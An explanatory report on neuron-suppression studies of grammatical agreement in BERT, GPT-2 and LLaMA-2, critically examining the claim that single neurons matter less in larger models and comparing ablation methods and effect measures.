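# Does suppressing grammar neurons have less effect in larger language models?

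## Grammatical agreement, neurons and what it means to suppress them

Language models are neural networks that assign probabilities to words in context. Modern ones rarely make grammatical mistakes, and researchers have found individual internal values, usually called neurons, that track particular grammatical features such as the plural. Researchers can switch these neurons off while the model runs and measure how much its grammar worsens. In *What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to Do with Knowledge?*, Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) reported a weaker effect in LLaMA-2, the largest of their three models, and attributed this to each neuron being relatively less important in a larger model. How much this comparison shows depends on what counts as a neuron and how it is suppressed, and studies differ on both.

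### Agreement and minimal pairs

Agreement means that related words in a sentence take matching grammatical forms. In English, a determiner agrees with its noun ("this book", "these books"), a present-tense verb with its subject ("she runs", "they run"), and a reflexive pronoun with the noun it refers back to. These rules suit experiments because the errors are easy to specify in advance. If an edit damages number agreement, the wrong answer is a single known word, such as "run" instead of "runs" after "she". Factual errors are harder to specify, and Niu and colleagues point out that countless wrong cities could replace Ottawa if an edit removes Canada's capital from a model.

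Linguists test such rules with minimal pairs, which are two sentences that differ in one feature, with only one of them grammatical. Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues (2019) built the standard English collection, *BLiMP*, using a program that filled grammar templates from a vocabulary of over 3,000 items. It contains 67 sets of 1,000 pairs, and 16 sets concern agreement. For example, "Rachelle had bought that chair" is paired with "Rachelle had bought that chairs", "These casseroles disgust Kayla" with "These casseroles disgusts Kayla", and "Many girls insulted themselves" with "Many girls insulted herself". A model passes a pair if it assigns the grammatical sentence a higher probability. Another method, closer to what neuron studies do, compares only the two critical words after a shared beginning. Warstadt and colleagues found that the two methods broadly agree when averaged over many sets.

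Agreement was already easy for models of that period. A GPT-2 model with 774 million parameters scored 93.3 percent on determiner-noun agreement and 89.0 percent on subject-verb agreement, while individual human raters scored 92.2 and 90.9 percent. Four versions of GPT-2, from 117 million to 1.56 billion parameters, all scored about 84 percent on the benchmark as a whole, so size made almost no difference. Within that range, a difference in accuracy between small and large models after an edit would be hard to attribute to a difference before it.

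The templates produce odd sentences such as "Sam ran around some glaciers", which Warstadt and colleagues consider harmless because both members of a pair are equally odd. *Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition* (2023) also criticises the sentences' low structural diversity. This is probably the more serious problem for neuron research, because a search over a thousand sentences with the same structure could pick out neurons tied to the template. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues, 2025) offers some reassurance. It found that the parts of seven models that responded most to BLiMP's violations overlapped significantly with the parts located using other benchmarks, which differ in sentence length and in how they were built.

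### Masked and left-to-right models

BERT is a masked model, which means it predicts a hidden word from the text on both sides. In "Carl cures ___ horses", it can use the plural noun, so it should give "those" a higher probability than "that". GPT-2 and LLaMA-2 predict each word only from the words before it. At the same blank they would have only "Carl cures", which doesn't show whether the noun is singular or plural. Their test therefore has to use the determiner to predict the noun. After "Craig explored that grocery", "store" should be more likely than "stores".

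BLiMP has sets of both kinds, but Niu and colleagues had to drop the sets in which the determiner varies when they studied GPT-2 and LLaMA-2. Their clearest neurons, which separate "this" and "that" from "these" and "those", therefore come only from BERT.

### How an MLP neuron changes a prediction

All three models are transformers. A transformer keeps a running state for each position in the text, a long list of numbers that passes from layer to layer. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between positions, and a feed-forward part, or MLP (multi-layer perceptron), which processes each position separately. Both parts add their output to the running state.

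Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, write the output of the feed-forward part as a sum over its neurons:

MLP(x) = m₁v₁ + m₂v₂ + … + mₙvₙ, where mᵢ = f(x · kᵢ)

Here x is the running state, kᵢ is a list of input weights, and f is a simple non-linear function. The result mᵢ is the neuron's activation, and it changes with every input. The output vector vᵢ is fixed once training ends. An MLP neuron thus has one direction in which it can push the running state, and its activation sets how hard it pushes. (LLaMA-2 computes the activation by a somewhat different formula, but the sum is the same.)

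To turn the final state into a prediction, the model multiplies it with a vector e for each word in the vocabulary, which gives the word a score, and then converts the scores into probabilities by exponentiating and normalising. Neuron i contributes mᵢ(e · vᵢ) to a word's score. When one compares two words the normalisation cancels, so the neuron's direct contribution to the choice between "these" and "this" is

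change in log [P(these) / P(this)] = mᵢ × (e_these − e_this) · vᵢ

Niu and colleagues searched for important neurons using hundreds of determiner-noun pairs. Their search found neuron 1094 in layer 9 of BERT (the tenth of twelve layers, since numbering starts at 0) for every pair with "these" or "those" and for none with "this" or "that". In an example with invented numbers, the neuron's activation is 2 for "Carl cures ___ horses", and its output vector gives 0.4 when multiplied with the vector for "these" and −0.1 with the vector for "this". The neuron then adds 0.8 to the score of "these" and subtracts 0.2 from the score of "this". This raises the log ratio by 1, which makes "these" about 2.7 times as probable relative to "this" as it would otherwise be. With "horse" instead of "horses", the activation would be near zero and the scores would barely change. When Niu and colleagues switched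 off the real neuron, plural words lost probability, including "two" and "several", which were not used in the search, and most singular words gained probability.

The arithmetic covers only the neuron's direct effect on the output. Later layers receive the state after the neuron has added to it, and they can amplify or offset its contribution. The formula also leaves out the rescaling that models apply along the way, and BERT transforms its final state once more before scoring words. Measuring the neuron's real effect requires running the model without it.

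Some neurons contribute far more to a model's prediction than others. Geva and colleagues studied cases where a layer of a 24-layer GPT-2 moved the word the model eventually predicted into first place. The ten strongest neurons in the layer added 1.3 to that word's score on average, compared with 0.01 for ten random neurons.

### MLP neurons and residual units

Some studies use "neuron" to mean one coordinate of the running state, which this report calls a residual unit. The two kinds of neuron are easy to confuse because each layer has thousands of both. An MLP neuron makes a single contribution spread over all the coordinates, whereas a residual unit holds the sum, at one coordinate, of the contributions from the word embedding, every attention part and every MLP neuron so far. Setting a residual unit to zero therefore removes part of everything the model has computed up to that point.

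Models also differ in how many neurons they have. In *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021) edited a version of BERT that has 12 layers of 3,072 MLP neurons each. Geva and colleagues give the same dimensions for the smallest GPT-2. The figures for LLaMA-2-7B are in a configuration file on Hugging Face, a platform that hosts models.

| Model | Context it uses | Layers | MLP neurons per layer | MLP neurons in total | Residual units per layer |
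|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | both sides | 12 | 3,072 | 36,864 | 768 |
| GPT-2 small | left only | 12 | 3,072 | 36,864 | 768 |
| LLaMA-2-7B | left only | 32 | 11,008 | 352,256 | 4,096 |

LLaMA-2-7B has roughly sixty times as many parameters as GPT-2 small but fewer than ten times as many MLP neurons, partly because each of its neurons has longer input and output vectors. How much bigger it is therefore depends on whether size is measured in parameters or neurons.

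These studies count different things as "neurons", so their results can't be compared by the number removed. *Linguistic Minimal Pairs Elicit Linguistic Similarity in Large Language Models* (2024) lists the chat version of LLaMA-2-7B with "4096 neurons per layer", which is the number of residual units. Kryvosheieva and colleagues also use residual units, which they call "units", and switch off the top 1 percent, or 768 units in the largest GPT-2. Niu and colleagues work with sets of one to a few dozen MLP neurons. Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, also use MLP neurons, but they take the top 0.1 percent of all MLP neurons in much larger models.

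### The knowledge neuron thesis

The method that Niu and colleagues applied to grammar was made for facts. Dai and colleagues proposed that the feed-forward layers of a transformer act as a memory, and that a handful of "knowledge neurons" in them express any given fact, such as that Dublin is the capital of Ireland. This is the knowledge neuron thesis. To find the neurons for a fact, they compute a score for each neuron on each prompt:

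score(i) = m̄ᵢ ∫₀¹ P′(αm̄ᵢ) dα

P(z) is the probability of the correct answer when the neuron's activation is fixed at z, P′ is its derivative, and m̄ᵢ is the neuron's normal activation. The integral runs from zero activation to m̄ᵢ. By the fundamental theorem of calculus it equals P(m̄ᵢ) − P(0), which is how much the probability of the correct answer would fall if that neuron alone were set to zero. (In practice Dai and colleagues approximate the integral in 20 steps.) The search therefore favours the neurons that should lower this probability most when removed individually. It doesn't measure the effect of removing several at once.

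They then keep the neurons that score at least a fifth of the maximum on a prompt, and among those, the ones that recur across most prompts for the same fact. They adjust the required share of prompts until an average of two to five neurons per fact remain. This target is the same whatever the model's size, so the procedure selects a much smaller fraction of the neurons in LLaMA-2 than in BERT.

The search found 4.13 neurons per fact in BERT. Setting their activations to zero lowered the probability of the correct answer by 29 percent on average, and doubling them raised it by 31 percent. Silencing neurons chosen only for being highly active changed it by just 1.5 percent. Niu and colleagues accept that such neurons exist but call the thesis "at best, an oversimplification", in part because the same search finds neurons for a purely grammatical pattern just as readily.

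### Suppression and its alternatives

Suppression, or zero ablation, means setting a neuron's activation to zero while the model runs. This removes the term mᵢvᵢ from the sum in the formula above. The weights don't change, so the model is intact on the next run.

Other experimenters use a different replacement value. Mean ablation gives the neuron its average activation over many inputs. Activation patching, also called resample ablation, copies in the neuron's activation from a different sentence. Han and colleagues do this with the two halves of a minimal pair, running the model on "the key is" with activations from "the keys are".

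The size of the effect depends on which intervention is used. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 3 in plural sentences and 1 in singular ones, averaging 2, and each unit of activation adds 0.5 to the log ratio in favour of the plural form. On a plural sentence, suppression sets the activation to zero and lowers the log ratio by 1.5, mean ablation lowers it by 0.5, and swapping in the singular activation lowers it by 1.0. If a second neuron has the same effect per unit but an activation of 2 in every sentence, it carries no information about number. Suppressing it still lowers the log ratio by 1.0, while the other two interventions change nothing. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) makes the general point that mean and resample ablation delete information that varies across inputs and preserve what is constant.

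Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, recommend swapping for that reason, and add that zero is not a special activation value in a model. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) also describes zero as arbitrary, though its main experiments rely on it. The objection seems somewhat weaker for MLP neurons than for other components, since an idle neuron in BERT or GPT-2 has an activation close to zero, while a residual unit has no such off state. But later layers were trained on the neuron's normal output, so suddenly setting it to zero can give them inputs that never occurred in training.

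When Kryvosheieva and colleagues switched from zero to mean ablation, they still found that ablating the selected units reduced accuracy more than ablating random ones. Han and colleagues got similar results with both methods in six models of 24 to 123 billion parameters. These checks test whether the selected neurons matter more than others. A comparison of effect sizes between two models could still depend on the method, because the models' neurons may differ in their usual level of activation.

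Rewriting weights differs from suppression and is permanent. In two case studies, Dai and colleagues altered the neurons' output vectors. To erase a relation such as place of birth, they set the vectors of 20 neurons to zero, which has the same effect as suppressing those neurons on every input. To replace a fact, they subtracted the word vector of the old answer from the output vector and added eight times that of the new one, so that the neuron pushed the output towards the new answer. ROME, an editing method published by Meng and colleagues in 2022, changes a whole weight matrix in a feed-forward layer. Niu and colleagues also tried ROME on LLaMA-2, and for three kinds of fact it installed the new answer in 100 percent of cases. The weaker effect they saw in that model is specific to suppression and to the few neurons they suppressed.

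## The reported result in BERT, GPT-2 and LLaMA-2

Niu and colleagues suppressed different numbers of neurons for different models and grammatical patterns, so their LLaMA-2 results depend partly on how they chose the neurons. Most of their analysis concerns BERT, where two neurons had a large effect that is easy to interpret. The suppression results for GPT-2 and LLaMA-2 and the remark about model size are in an appendix.

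### Searching for agreement neurons

The search uses the method that Dai and colleagues designed for facts, but with prompts such as "Carl cures ___ horses". A neuron's score on a prompt is again the amount of probability that the correct word would lose without it, calculated with a method called integrated gradients. If BERT's probability for "those" would drop from 0.40 to 0.30 without the neuron, the neuron's score is 0.10. If that is the highest score on the prompt, the 20 percent cut-off keeps every neuron that scores at least 0.02.

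The search then keeps the neurons that passed on at least 70 percent of a group of prompts. If fewer than two neurons remain, the required share drops by 5 percentage points, and if more than five remain, it rises by 5 points. This repeats until two to five neurons remain. For example, suppose the four most frequent neurons pass on 95, 68, 66 and 52 percent of the prompts. Only the first meets the 70 percent requirement, so the requirement drops to 65 percent, which three neurons meet, and the search stops.

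Two properties of this procedure matter for comparing models. Both cut-offs are relative, so the search can return a few neurons even from a model in which no neuron has much influence. Also, the score depends only on the correct word, so a neuron that doubles the probability of both "those" and "that" can score highly without improving agreement.

Niu and colleagues then selected neurons by hand. For each model and pattern, they looked for neurons that recurred in prompts with a given property, such as a singular noun, and tested whether suppressing them significantly changed the model's behaviour. Because they chose neurons partly by the effect of suppressing them, the size of that effect is not an independent check on the search. The final sets range from one neuron to 34, varying between models and patterns, and they leave the reason for this variation to future work.

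### The singular and plural neurons in BERT

The main experiment uses the BLiMP set in which the determiner varies. Its 1,000 sentence pairs contain 283 distinct combinations of a determiner and a noun, such as "those horses". Niu and colleagues inserted each combination into all 1,000 sentences and ran a separate search for each combination, so only the context varied within a search.

The plural neuron, neuron 1094 in layer 9, separated the plural combinations from the singular ones without exception. The singular neuron, neuron 2096 in layer 10, was less consistent, appearing for 93 percent of the combinations with "this", 75 percent of those with "that" and none of the plural ones. The full list in the appendix has 88 and 81 percent instead, with no explanation for the difference. The same two neurons also appeared for three related sets, which add irregular nouns, an adjective between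 determiner and noun, or both.

Other neurons appeared almost as often. Neuron 1835 in layer 11 appeared for about 90 percent of the singular combinations, but also for 3 percent of those with "these", where its scores were very high. Niu and colleagues left it out because suppressing it didn't separate singular from plural words well. Some neurons seem specific to a single word. Neuron 2686 in layer 11, for example, appeared for 85 percent of the combinations with "that" and none with "this", according to the same list.

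Niu has published a tutorial, *Knowledge Neuron Suppression*, that suppresses the plural neuron with a hook, a small function that intervenes while BERT runs, and compares the probabilities of candidate words before and after. The paper reports the difference as a symmetrised percentage change:

change = (p_after − p_before) / min(p_after, p_before)

For increases, this is the ordinary percentage change. For decreases, the change is divided by the new, lower probability, so a fall from 0.2 to 0.1 counts as −100 percent and a fall from 0.2 to 0.05 as −300 percent. Doubling and halving a probability are therefore changes of equal size with opposite signs, and a change of −100 percent doesn't mean that the word's probability has fallen to zero.

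Niu and colleagues' poster at ICLR 2024, a machine-learning conference, gives the changes for the four determiners. The changes are in the directions one would expect from suppressing the plural neuron.

| Word | Reported change | Factor by which the probability changed | Ordinary percentage change |
|---|---|---|---|
| this | +316% | 4.16 | +316% |
| that | +208% | 3.08 | +208% |
| these | −124% | 0.45 | −55% |
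| those | −158% | 0.39 | −61% |

If these averages held for a single prompt, the probability of "these" relative to "this" would fall by a factor of about nine, and that of "those" relative to "that" by a factor of about eight. This is a large effect for one or two neurons out of 36,864.

Suppressing the neurons rarely changed which word BERT ranked higher, however. Accuracy on the main set fell from 100 to 94.8 percent, the largest drop that Niu and colleagues observed. It fell from 99.5 to 96.9 percent with irregular nouns, from 97.1 to 94.4 with an intervening adjective, and from 97.4 to 95.4 with both. BERT usually rates the correct word so much more probable than the wrong one that even a large relative change leaves it ahead. If "these" starts out 100 times as probable as "this", a ninefold drop in that ratio still leaves it about 11 times as probable.

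The neuron's effect on words outside the search, such as "two" and "several", is better evidence than its effect on the four determiners, because the search could not have picked the neuron for its effect on words it didn't include. The neuron had little effect on words without grammatical number, such as "the".

One exception is "scattered", which also lost a significant amount of probability. English grammar allows it with a singular noun, as in "scattered rioting", but it occurs more often with plurals. The probabilities of "any", "all" and "unified" also changed, though less. Niu and colleagues infer that the neuron reflects which words tend to occur together and only resembles a rule of grammar. On the poster, they state that the two neurons "are not grammatical number KNs" (knowledge neurons).

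The singular neuron had the opposite effect on most words, but a weaker one. The poster's scale for it ends at 100 percent in either direction, while the plural neuron's extends to 500 percent. "Unique", "single" and "sole" did not fit the pattern. Niu and colleagues suspect that BERT identifies plurals more easily because it splits words into pieces, which often exposes the plural ending. The two neurons differed considerably in their effect even though they were in the same model and were chosen by the same method for two halves of the same pattern. A difference between two models could arise in the same way if it rests on a few neurons in each.

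### Grammar neurons and knowledge

Niu and colleagues used the grammar experiments to argue against the knowledge neuron thesis, because the search for neurons worked about equally well for facts and for agreement. In BERT, the neurons for facts and for determiner-noun agreement are mostly in the top layers. A measure of how similar the scores are across prompts ranged from 0.55 to 0.67 for agreement, within the range for facts (0.21 to 0.87). They take this as a sign that one mechanism may handle both.

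But Niu and colleagues don't conclude that the neurons store knowledge of grammar. If a change in probability measured how much knowledge a neuron holds, suppressing the neuron should often change the model's answer, but it seldom did. Facts are no easier to edit this way. In an evaluation by other researchers, edits to knowledge neurons succeeded in 1.66 to 47.86 percent of cases, depending on the model and dataset. The response of "scattered" also suggests that the neurons encode word associations. Niu and colleagues say that the feed-forward layers store "token expression patterns" and attribute the final decision to the rest of the model.

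ROME, the method that rewrites a weight matrix, had similar limits. After an edit that moved Canada's capital to Rome, GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2, completed "The capital of Canada is" with "Rome" but still continued "Ottawa is the capital of" with "Canada". Edits carried over to the reversed relation in about a quarter of cases in GPT-2 XL and a third in LLaMA-2. When an edit changed a person's field of work, the matching occupation also changed in 52 percent of cases in GPT-2 XL and 58 percent in LLaMA-2. Edits to grammar were equally narrow. Changing "are" to "is" after "The authors near the taxi drivers" affected sentences about the authors but not ones about pilots. LLaMA-2 was slightly easier to edit than the smaller GPT-2 XL on all of these measures, so whatever made suppression weaker in LLaMA-2 did not make it resistant to edits in general.

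In *Knowledge Localization*, Chen, Cao and colleagues (2025) also question the thesis. They argue that it may be too rigid to assume, as the thesis does, that a few neurons hold each fact. If several neurons or other components contribute to an answer, model size isn't needed to explain why suppressing a few of them has a weak effect.

### The neurons chosen in GPT-2 and LLaMA-2

The two BERT neurons have no counterparts in GPT-2 and LLaMA-2, because these models can't use the noun to predict an earlier determiner. Niu and colleagues instead searched them for neurons that predict the noun after a determiner, the verb after a subject, or a reflexive pronoun such as "himself". They list sets of the following sizes.

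| Word the model predicts | Property | BERT | GPT-2 | LLaMA-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Determiner before a noun | singular | 1 | – | – |
| | plural | 1 | – | – |
| Noun after a determiner | singular | 34 | 14 | 7 |
| | plural | 27 | 16 | 10 |
| Verb after a regular subject | singular | 3 | 5 | 1 |
| | plural | 2 | 10 | 3 |
| Reflexive pronoun, by number | singular | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| | plural | 1 | 2 | 4 |
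| Reflexive pronoun, by gender | masculine | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| | feminine | 2 | 5 | 5 |

The sets don't grow with the model. The appendix compares GPT-2 and LLaMA-2 on the verb pattern. The GPT-2 sets have five and ten neurons and the LLaMA-2 sets have one and three, although LLaMA-2 has almost ten times as many neurons to choose from.

The neurons' positions also differ between GPT-2 and LLaMA-2. When the models predict a noun after a determiner, 11 of the 14 singular neurons in GPT-2 are in layer 0, the first layer. These neurons affect the prediction mainly through later layers, since only a small part of their output reaches the end directly. In LLaMA-2, all seven singular neurons for this task are in the last two of 32 layers, so little computation remains between them and the output. Its only singular neuron for verbs is in the last layer.

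In BERT, some neurons are linked to the same grammatical number across patterns. Neuron 1350 in layer 11 is in the singular sets for nouns after a determiner and in the singular set for sentences such as "The dress crumples", where BERT predicts the subject noun from the verb. Neuron 1178 in layer 10 is in the corresponding plural sets.

The LLaMA-2 sets are less orderly. Neuron 5279 in layer 30 is in the plural set for verbs but also in the singular sets for nouns and reflexive pronouns. This could be because singular nouns and plural verbs in English both usually lack the ending -s ("book", "run"). It is harder to explain neuron 3619 in the same layer, which is in the plural set for regular nouns and the singular set for irregular ones. Similarly, neuron 1871 in layer 7 of GPT-2 is in the plural set for nouns directly after a determiner and in the singular set when an adjective comes between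 them. Some of these neurons may make certain words more likely regardless of grammatical number. The search can't rule this out because it doesn't take the incorrect word into account.

The LLaMA-2 neuron sets also vary more with sentence type than the GPT-2 sets do. For GPT-2, Niu and colleagues list the same five singular and ten plural neurons for verbs with regular subjects, irregular subjects, and subjects followed by a distracting second noun. For LLaMA-2, the singular neuron stays the same, but the plural sets for regular and irregular subjects share only neuron 5279.

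### Differences in localisation between the models

Niu and colleagues calculated three scores to compare how well the search worked. The first is the average number of neurons found at the initial threshold of 70 percent. The second is the average threshold at which the search ended with two to five neurons. The third measures how similar the pattern of neuron scores is from prompt to prompt, without using either cut-off.

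For this similarity measure, they treat the scores of all neurons on one prompt as a vector and scale it to length 1. They combine the n vectors into a matrix and calculate its largest singular value, σ₁, which reflects how far the vectors point in a common direction. The measure is then

R² = (σ₁² − 1) / (n − 1)

If all prompts give the same pattern, σ₁² equals n and R² is 1. If no two patterns have anything in common, σ₁² is 1 and R² is 0. With only two prompts, R² is the absolute value of the cosine similarity of their vectors.

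The scores below are for predicting a noun after a determiner, which all three models can do.

| Sentences | Score | BERT | GPT-2 | LLaMA-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular noun | neurons at 70% | 3.94 | 0.06 | 3.38 |
| | final threshold | 0.71 | 0.45 | 0.44 |
| | R² | 0.56 | 0.15 | 0.24 |
| Irregular noun | neurons at 70% | 5.53 | 1.32 | 4.93 |
| | final threshold | 0.73 | 0.58 | 0.48 |
| | R² | 0.64 | 0.24 | 0.46 |
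| Regular noun after an adjective | neurons at 70% | 8.88 | 1.31 | 3.38 |
| | final threshold | 0.78 | 0.62 | 0.44 |
| | R² | 0.67 | 0.17 | 0.24 |
| Irregular noun after an adjective | neurons at 70% | 9.79 | 0.12 | 4.55 |
| | final threshold | 0.78 | 0.51 | 0.45 |
| | R² | 0.67 | 0.15 | 0.48 |

(For LLaMA-2, the scores for regular nouns with and without an adjective are identical, and so are the lists of neurons. It's possible that one search supplied both entries.)

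In BERT, mostly the same neurons score highly on every prompt. In GPT-2, the high-scoring neurons vary so much between prompts that the search usually found none for regular nouns at the initial threshold. LLaMA-2 falls between the two on R². This ordering doesn't follow size, since BERT and GPT-2 have the same number of neurons and LLaMA-2 is far larger than both. BERT's access to words on both sides of the gap may matter more than size. R² also doesn't measure how much influence a neuron has. A model could use the same neurons on every prompt even if each contributed very little.

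Low final thresholds may also explain a weak effect in LLaMA-2, where the search ended at 44 to 48 percent on average, compared with 71 to 78 percent in BERT. Many of the neurons it returned had therefore passed the 20 percent cut on fewer than half of the prompts. Suppressing such a neuron should do little on the remaining prompts, which reduces the average effect regardless of model size. However, GPT-2's thresholds were also low, and suppression had a clear effect there. The appendix has no localisation scores for verbs, so one can't check directly whether this explanation applies to the pattern the claim about size is based on.

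### The weaker effect in LLaMA-2

Niu and colleagues plot the effects on verbs for GPT-2 and LLaMA-2 as bars without printed values, so readers can only estimate their size from the axes.

| Model | Suppressed neurons | Range of the axis | Largest change in probability this allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 5 singular | −200% to 0% | falls to a third |
| GPT-2 | 10 plural | −200% to +200% | falls to a third or triples |
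| LLaMA-2 | 1 singular | −7% to +2% | falls by about 7% |
| LLaMA-2 | 3 plural | 0% to +20% | rises by a fifth |

In GPT-2, suppressing the singular neurons made singular verbs significantly less likely and left plural verbs almost unchanged. The plural neurons had a stronger effect. An effect at the limit of the GPT-2 plot's axis would lower a verb's probability from 0.30 to 0.10. In LLaMA-2, suppressing the singular neuron would lower it no further than 0.28. The plots for the two models use different lists of verbs, but the difference is so large that these particular interventions clearly had less effect in LLaMA-2.

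Suppressing the plural neurons in LLaMA-2 also made the plotted verbs more likely, if it changed them at all, since the plot's axis starts at zero and goes up. If these neurons support plural verbs, suppressing them should make those verbs less likely, as it did in GPT-2. The score for each neuron also predicts a fall in the correct word's probability on the prompts that led the search to select it. Averaging could account for part of this. If a verb rises from 0.001 to 0.002 on one prompt and falls from 0.5 to 0.4 on another, the mean symmetrised change is +37.5 percent, even though the verb lost far more probability on the second prompt than it gained on the first. It is also possible that suppressing the three neurons together has little effect on agreement. In that case, the small effect would not show how important LLaMA-2's real agreement neurons are, if it has any.

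Niu and colleagues offer a different explanation for the weaker effect of suppression, which is that "as the model becomes larger, the relative importance of each neuron becomes smaller". They repeat this in the caption of the plot, but they do not define relative importance, measure it in any of the models or cite evidence that it declines with size. Their argument against the knowledge neuron thesis doesn't depend on this explanation.

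The evidence for the explanation comes from one version of LLaMA-2, with 7 billion parameters, tested on one set of sentences, those with regular subjects. No plot shows the same pattern in all three models. BERT's strong effect is on determiners and the LLaMA-2 result is on verbs, so LLaMA-2 can be compared directly only with the smallest GPT-2. The accuracy figures after suppression cover only BERT. The plots also don't show the effect of suppressing random neurons, so they can't establish whether a change of a few percent in LLaMA-2 is more than suppressing any neuron would cause.

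Niu and colleagues suppressed agreement neurons only in the smallest version of GPT-2, although they used GPT-2 XL, which has about 1.5 billion parameters, in their experiments with ROME. Running the same search and test on both versions would have given a more informative comparison, because it would have varied the size within a single model family.

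## Measuring how much an edit changes a model's grammar

Even within one model family, the apparent effect of suppression depends on the measure. Niu and colleagues plot changes in the probability of single words, while other studies compare two words, count wrong answers or measure how far the model's whole output shifts. These measures can rank the same two edits in opposite orders, mainly because they depend in different ways on how confident the model was before the edit.

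### Changes in a word's probability

A neuron adds to a word's score, and the model exponentiates the scores to get probabilities. The effect of a fixed addition is therefore constant only on the scale of log-odds, log [p / (1 − p)]. If a word's score falls by 1 and all other scores stay the same, its log-odds also fall by 1. The change in its probability depends on where it started:

| Probability before | Probability after | Change in percentage points | Symmetrised change |
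|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.973 | −1.7 | −2% |
| 0.9 | 0.77 | −13 | −17% |
| 0.5 | 0.27 | −23 | −86% |
| 0.1 | 0.039 | −6 | −155% |
| 0.01 | 0.0037 | −0.6 | −170% |

The last column uses the symmetrised formula that Niu and colleagues chose. For a push that lowers the log-odds by d, the formula gives −(eᵈ − 1)(1 − p), where p is the probability before the edit. The same push looks nine times larger at a starting probability of 0.1 than at 0.9. Measured in percentage points, it looks about half as large at 0.1 as at 0.9.

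Heimersheim and Nanda give a similar example where adding 2 to a score raises a probability by either 1 or 40 percentage points. The choice of measure also matters in real experiments. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) describes patching the feed-forward layers of GPT-2 XL to find where the model processes a fact. The last word-piece of the subject stood out by a ratio of 4.33 when measured by probability, but only 1.22 when measured by the difference between two scores.

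A high starting probability probably doesn't fully explain the weak effect in LLaMA-2. For singular verbs, the lower limit of the plot was −200 percent for GPT-2 and −7 percent for LLaMA-2. For a rare word, −200 percent corresponds to a push of about 1.1. By the formula above, the same push would produce −7 percent only if the verb started at a probability of about 0.965, and few sentences make one particular verb that predictable after the subject.

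The probability of a single word is also a weak measure of grammar because it can change when number agreement does not. If an edit shifts probability from "runs" to "was", for example, the model still predicts a singular verb.

### The agreement gap

The agreement gap avoids this by comparing the two forms directly:

G = log [P(correct form) / P(incorrect form)]

The gap is the correct verb form's score minus the incorrect form's score, so anything that raises or lowers both scores equally cancels out. Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, measured it in Pythia, a family of open models, using sentence openings such as "The key to the cabinet", followed by "is" or "are". At the end of training, the average gap was 3.48 in a model with 1 billion parameters, and the median across ten models with 410 million parameters was 3.39. A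 gap of this size makes the correct form roughly 30 times as probable as the incorrect one.

When several measures disagree, Heimersheim and Nanda trust this kind most, but they warn that it can mislead when an edit damages the model in general. Such damage tends to make the output more uniform, which shrinks the gap even if the suppressed neurons have nothing to do with grammatical number. Checking the two probabilities separately and suppressing random neurons for comparison both help detect this problem.

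The average gap can also be large when a model fails on particular sentences. The larger Pythia model's average gap rose from 3.21 to 3.48 between an early stage of training and the end, but its accuracy fell from 99.0 to 94.8 percent. The errors at the end came from sentences in which a noun of the opposite number stood between the subject and the verb, as in "The key to the cabinets".

Some studies divide the change by the original gap. Yao and colleagues define the "necessity" of a set of neurons as the fraction of the gap that disappears under mean ablation. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) uses a similar fraction for a task in which the model chooses between two names. An edit that lowers the gap by 1 removes half of a gap of 2 but only an eighth of a gap of 8. The absolute change measures the size of the edit's effect, while the fraction measures how much the model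 depends on the edited neurons. Niu and colleagues' explanation, that each neuron has less relative importance, is closer to a claim about the fraction, which they did not measure.

### The natural indirect effect

Finlayson, Shieber and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Mechanisms in Neural Language Models*, wanted to know how much of the information about the subject's number passes through a given neuron. They first run the model on a prompt such as "The athlete" and record the ratio of the incorrect to the correct verb form:

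y = P(confuse) / P(confuses)

They then run "The athlete" again with the neuron's activation copied in from "The athletes". The natural indirect effect is the relative change in the ratio, averaged over prompts:

NIE = average of (y_after / y_before − 1)

If the copied activation lowers the agreement gap on a prompt by d, the effect on that prompt is eᵈ − 1. The starting gap cancels, so the same reduction gives the same effect whether the model was confident or unsure. But because the effect grows exponentially with d, a few prompts can dominate the average. If a neuron lowers the gap by 0.1 on nine prompts and by 3 on the tenth, the average effect is 2.0, the same as for a neuron that lowers the gap by 1.1 on every prompt.

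Finlayson and colleagues also calculate a total effect by swapping the subject itself. In simple sentences, it ranged from about 1,000 to 5,000 across five sizes of GPT-2. If all prompts behaved alike, these values would correspond to average agreement gaps of about 3.5 and 4.3, which are much closer together. They had expected larger models to have larger total effects but did not find this, although the indirect effects of single neurons did vary with size.

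Like any swap between singular and plural, the method misses neurons whose activation is the same for both.

### Flipped minimal pairs

The simplest measure is the share of minimal pairs for which the model prefers the wrong sentence after the edit. An edit flips a pair only if it lowers the agreement gap by more than the gap's original size. Suppose two invented models are each tested on four pairs, with gaps of 1, 2, 3 and 4 in the first model and 4, 5, 6 and 7 in the second. If suppressing a neuron lowers every gap by 2.5, accuracy drops from 100 to 50 percent in the first model but stays at 100 percent in the second. Even lowering every gap by 3.9, which makes the correct form about 49 times less probable relative to the incorrect one, would cause no errors in the second model.

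BERT behaved much like the second model. Suppressing its plural neuron shifted the gap between "these" and "this" by 2.2, but accuracy fell by at most 5.2 points. However, one can't assume that LLaMA-2 has larger gaps than GPT-2 just because it is larger, since total effects did not grow consistently with size in GPT-2.

Counting flips also makes it hard to tell how much each neuron contributes. Suppose three neurons each contribute 1.2 to a gap of 3. Removing any one leaves a gap of 1.8 and no error, so each seems unimportant. Removing all three leaves a gap of −0.6, and the answer flips. If the experimenter removes them one at a time, the last one removed appears to have caused the error.

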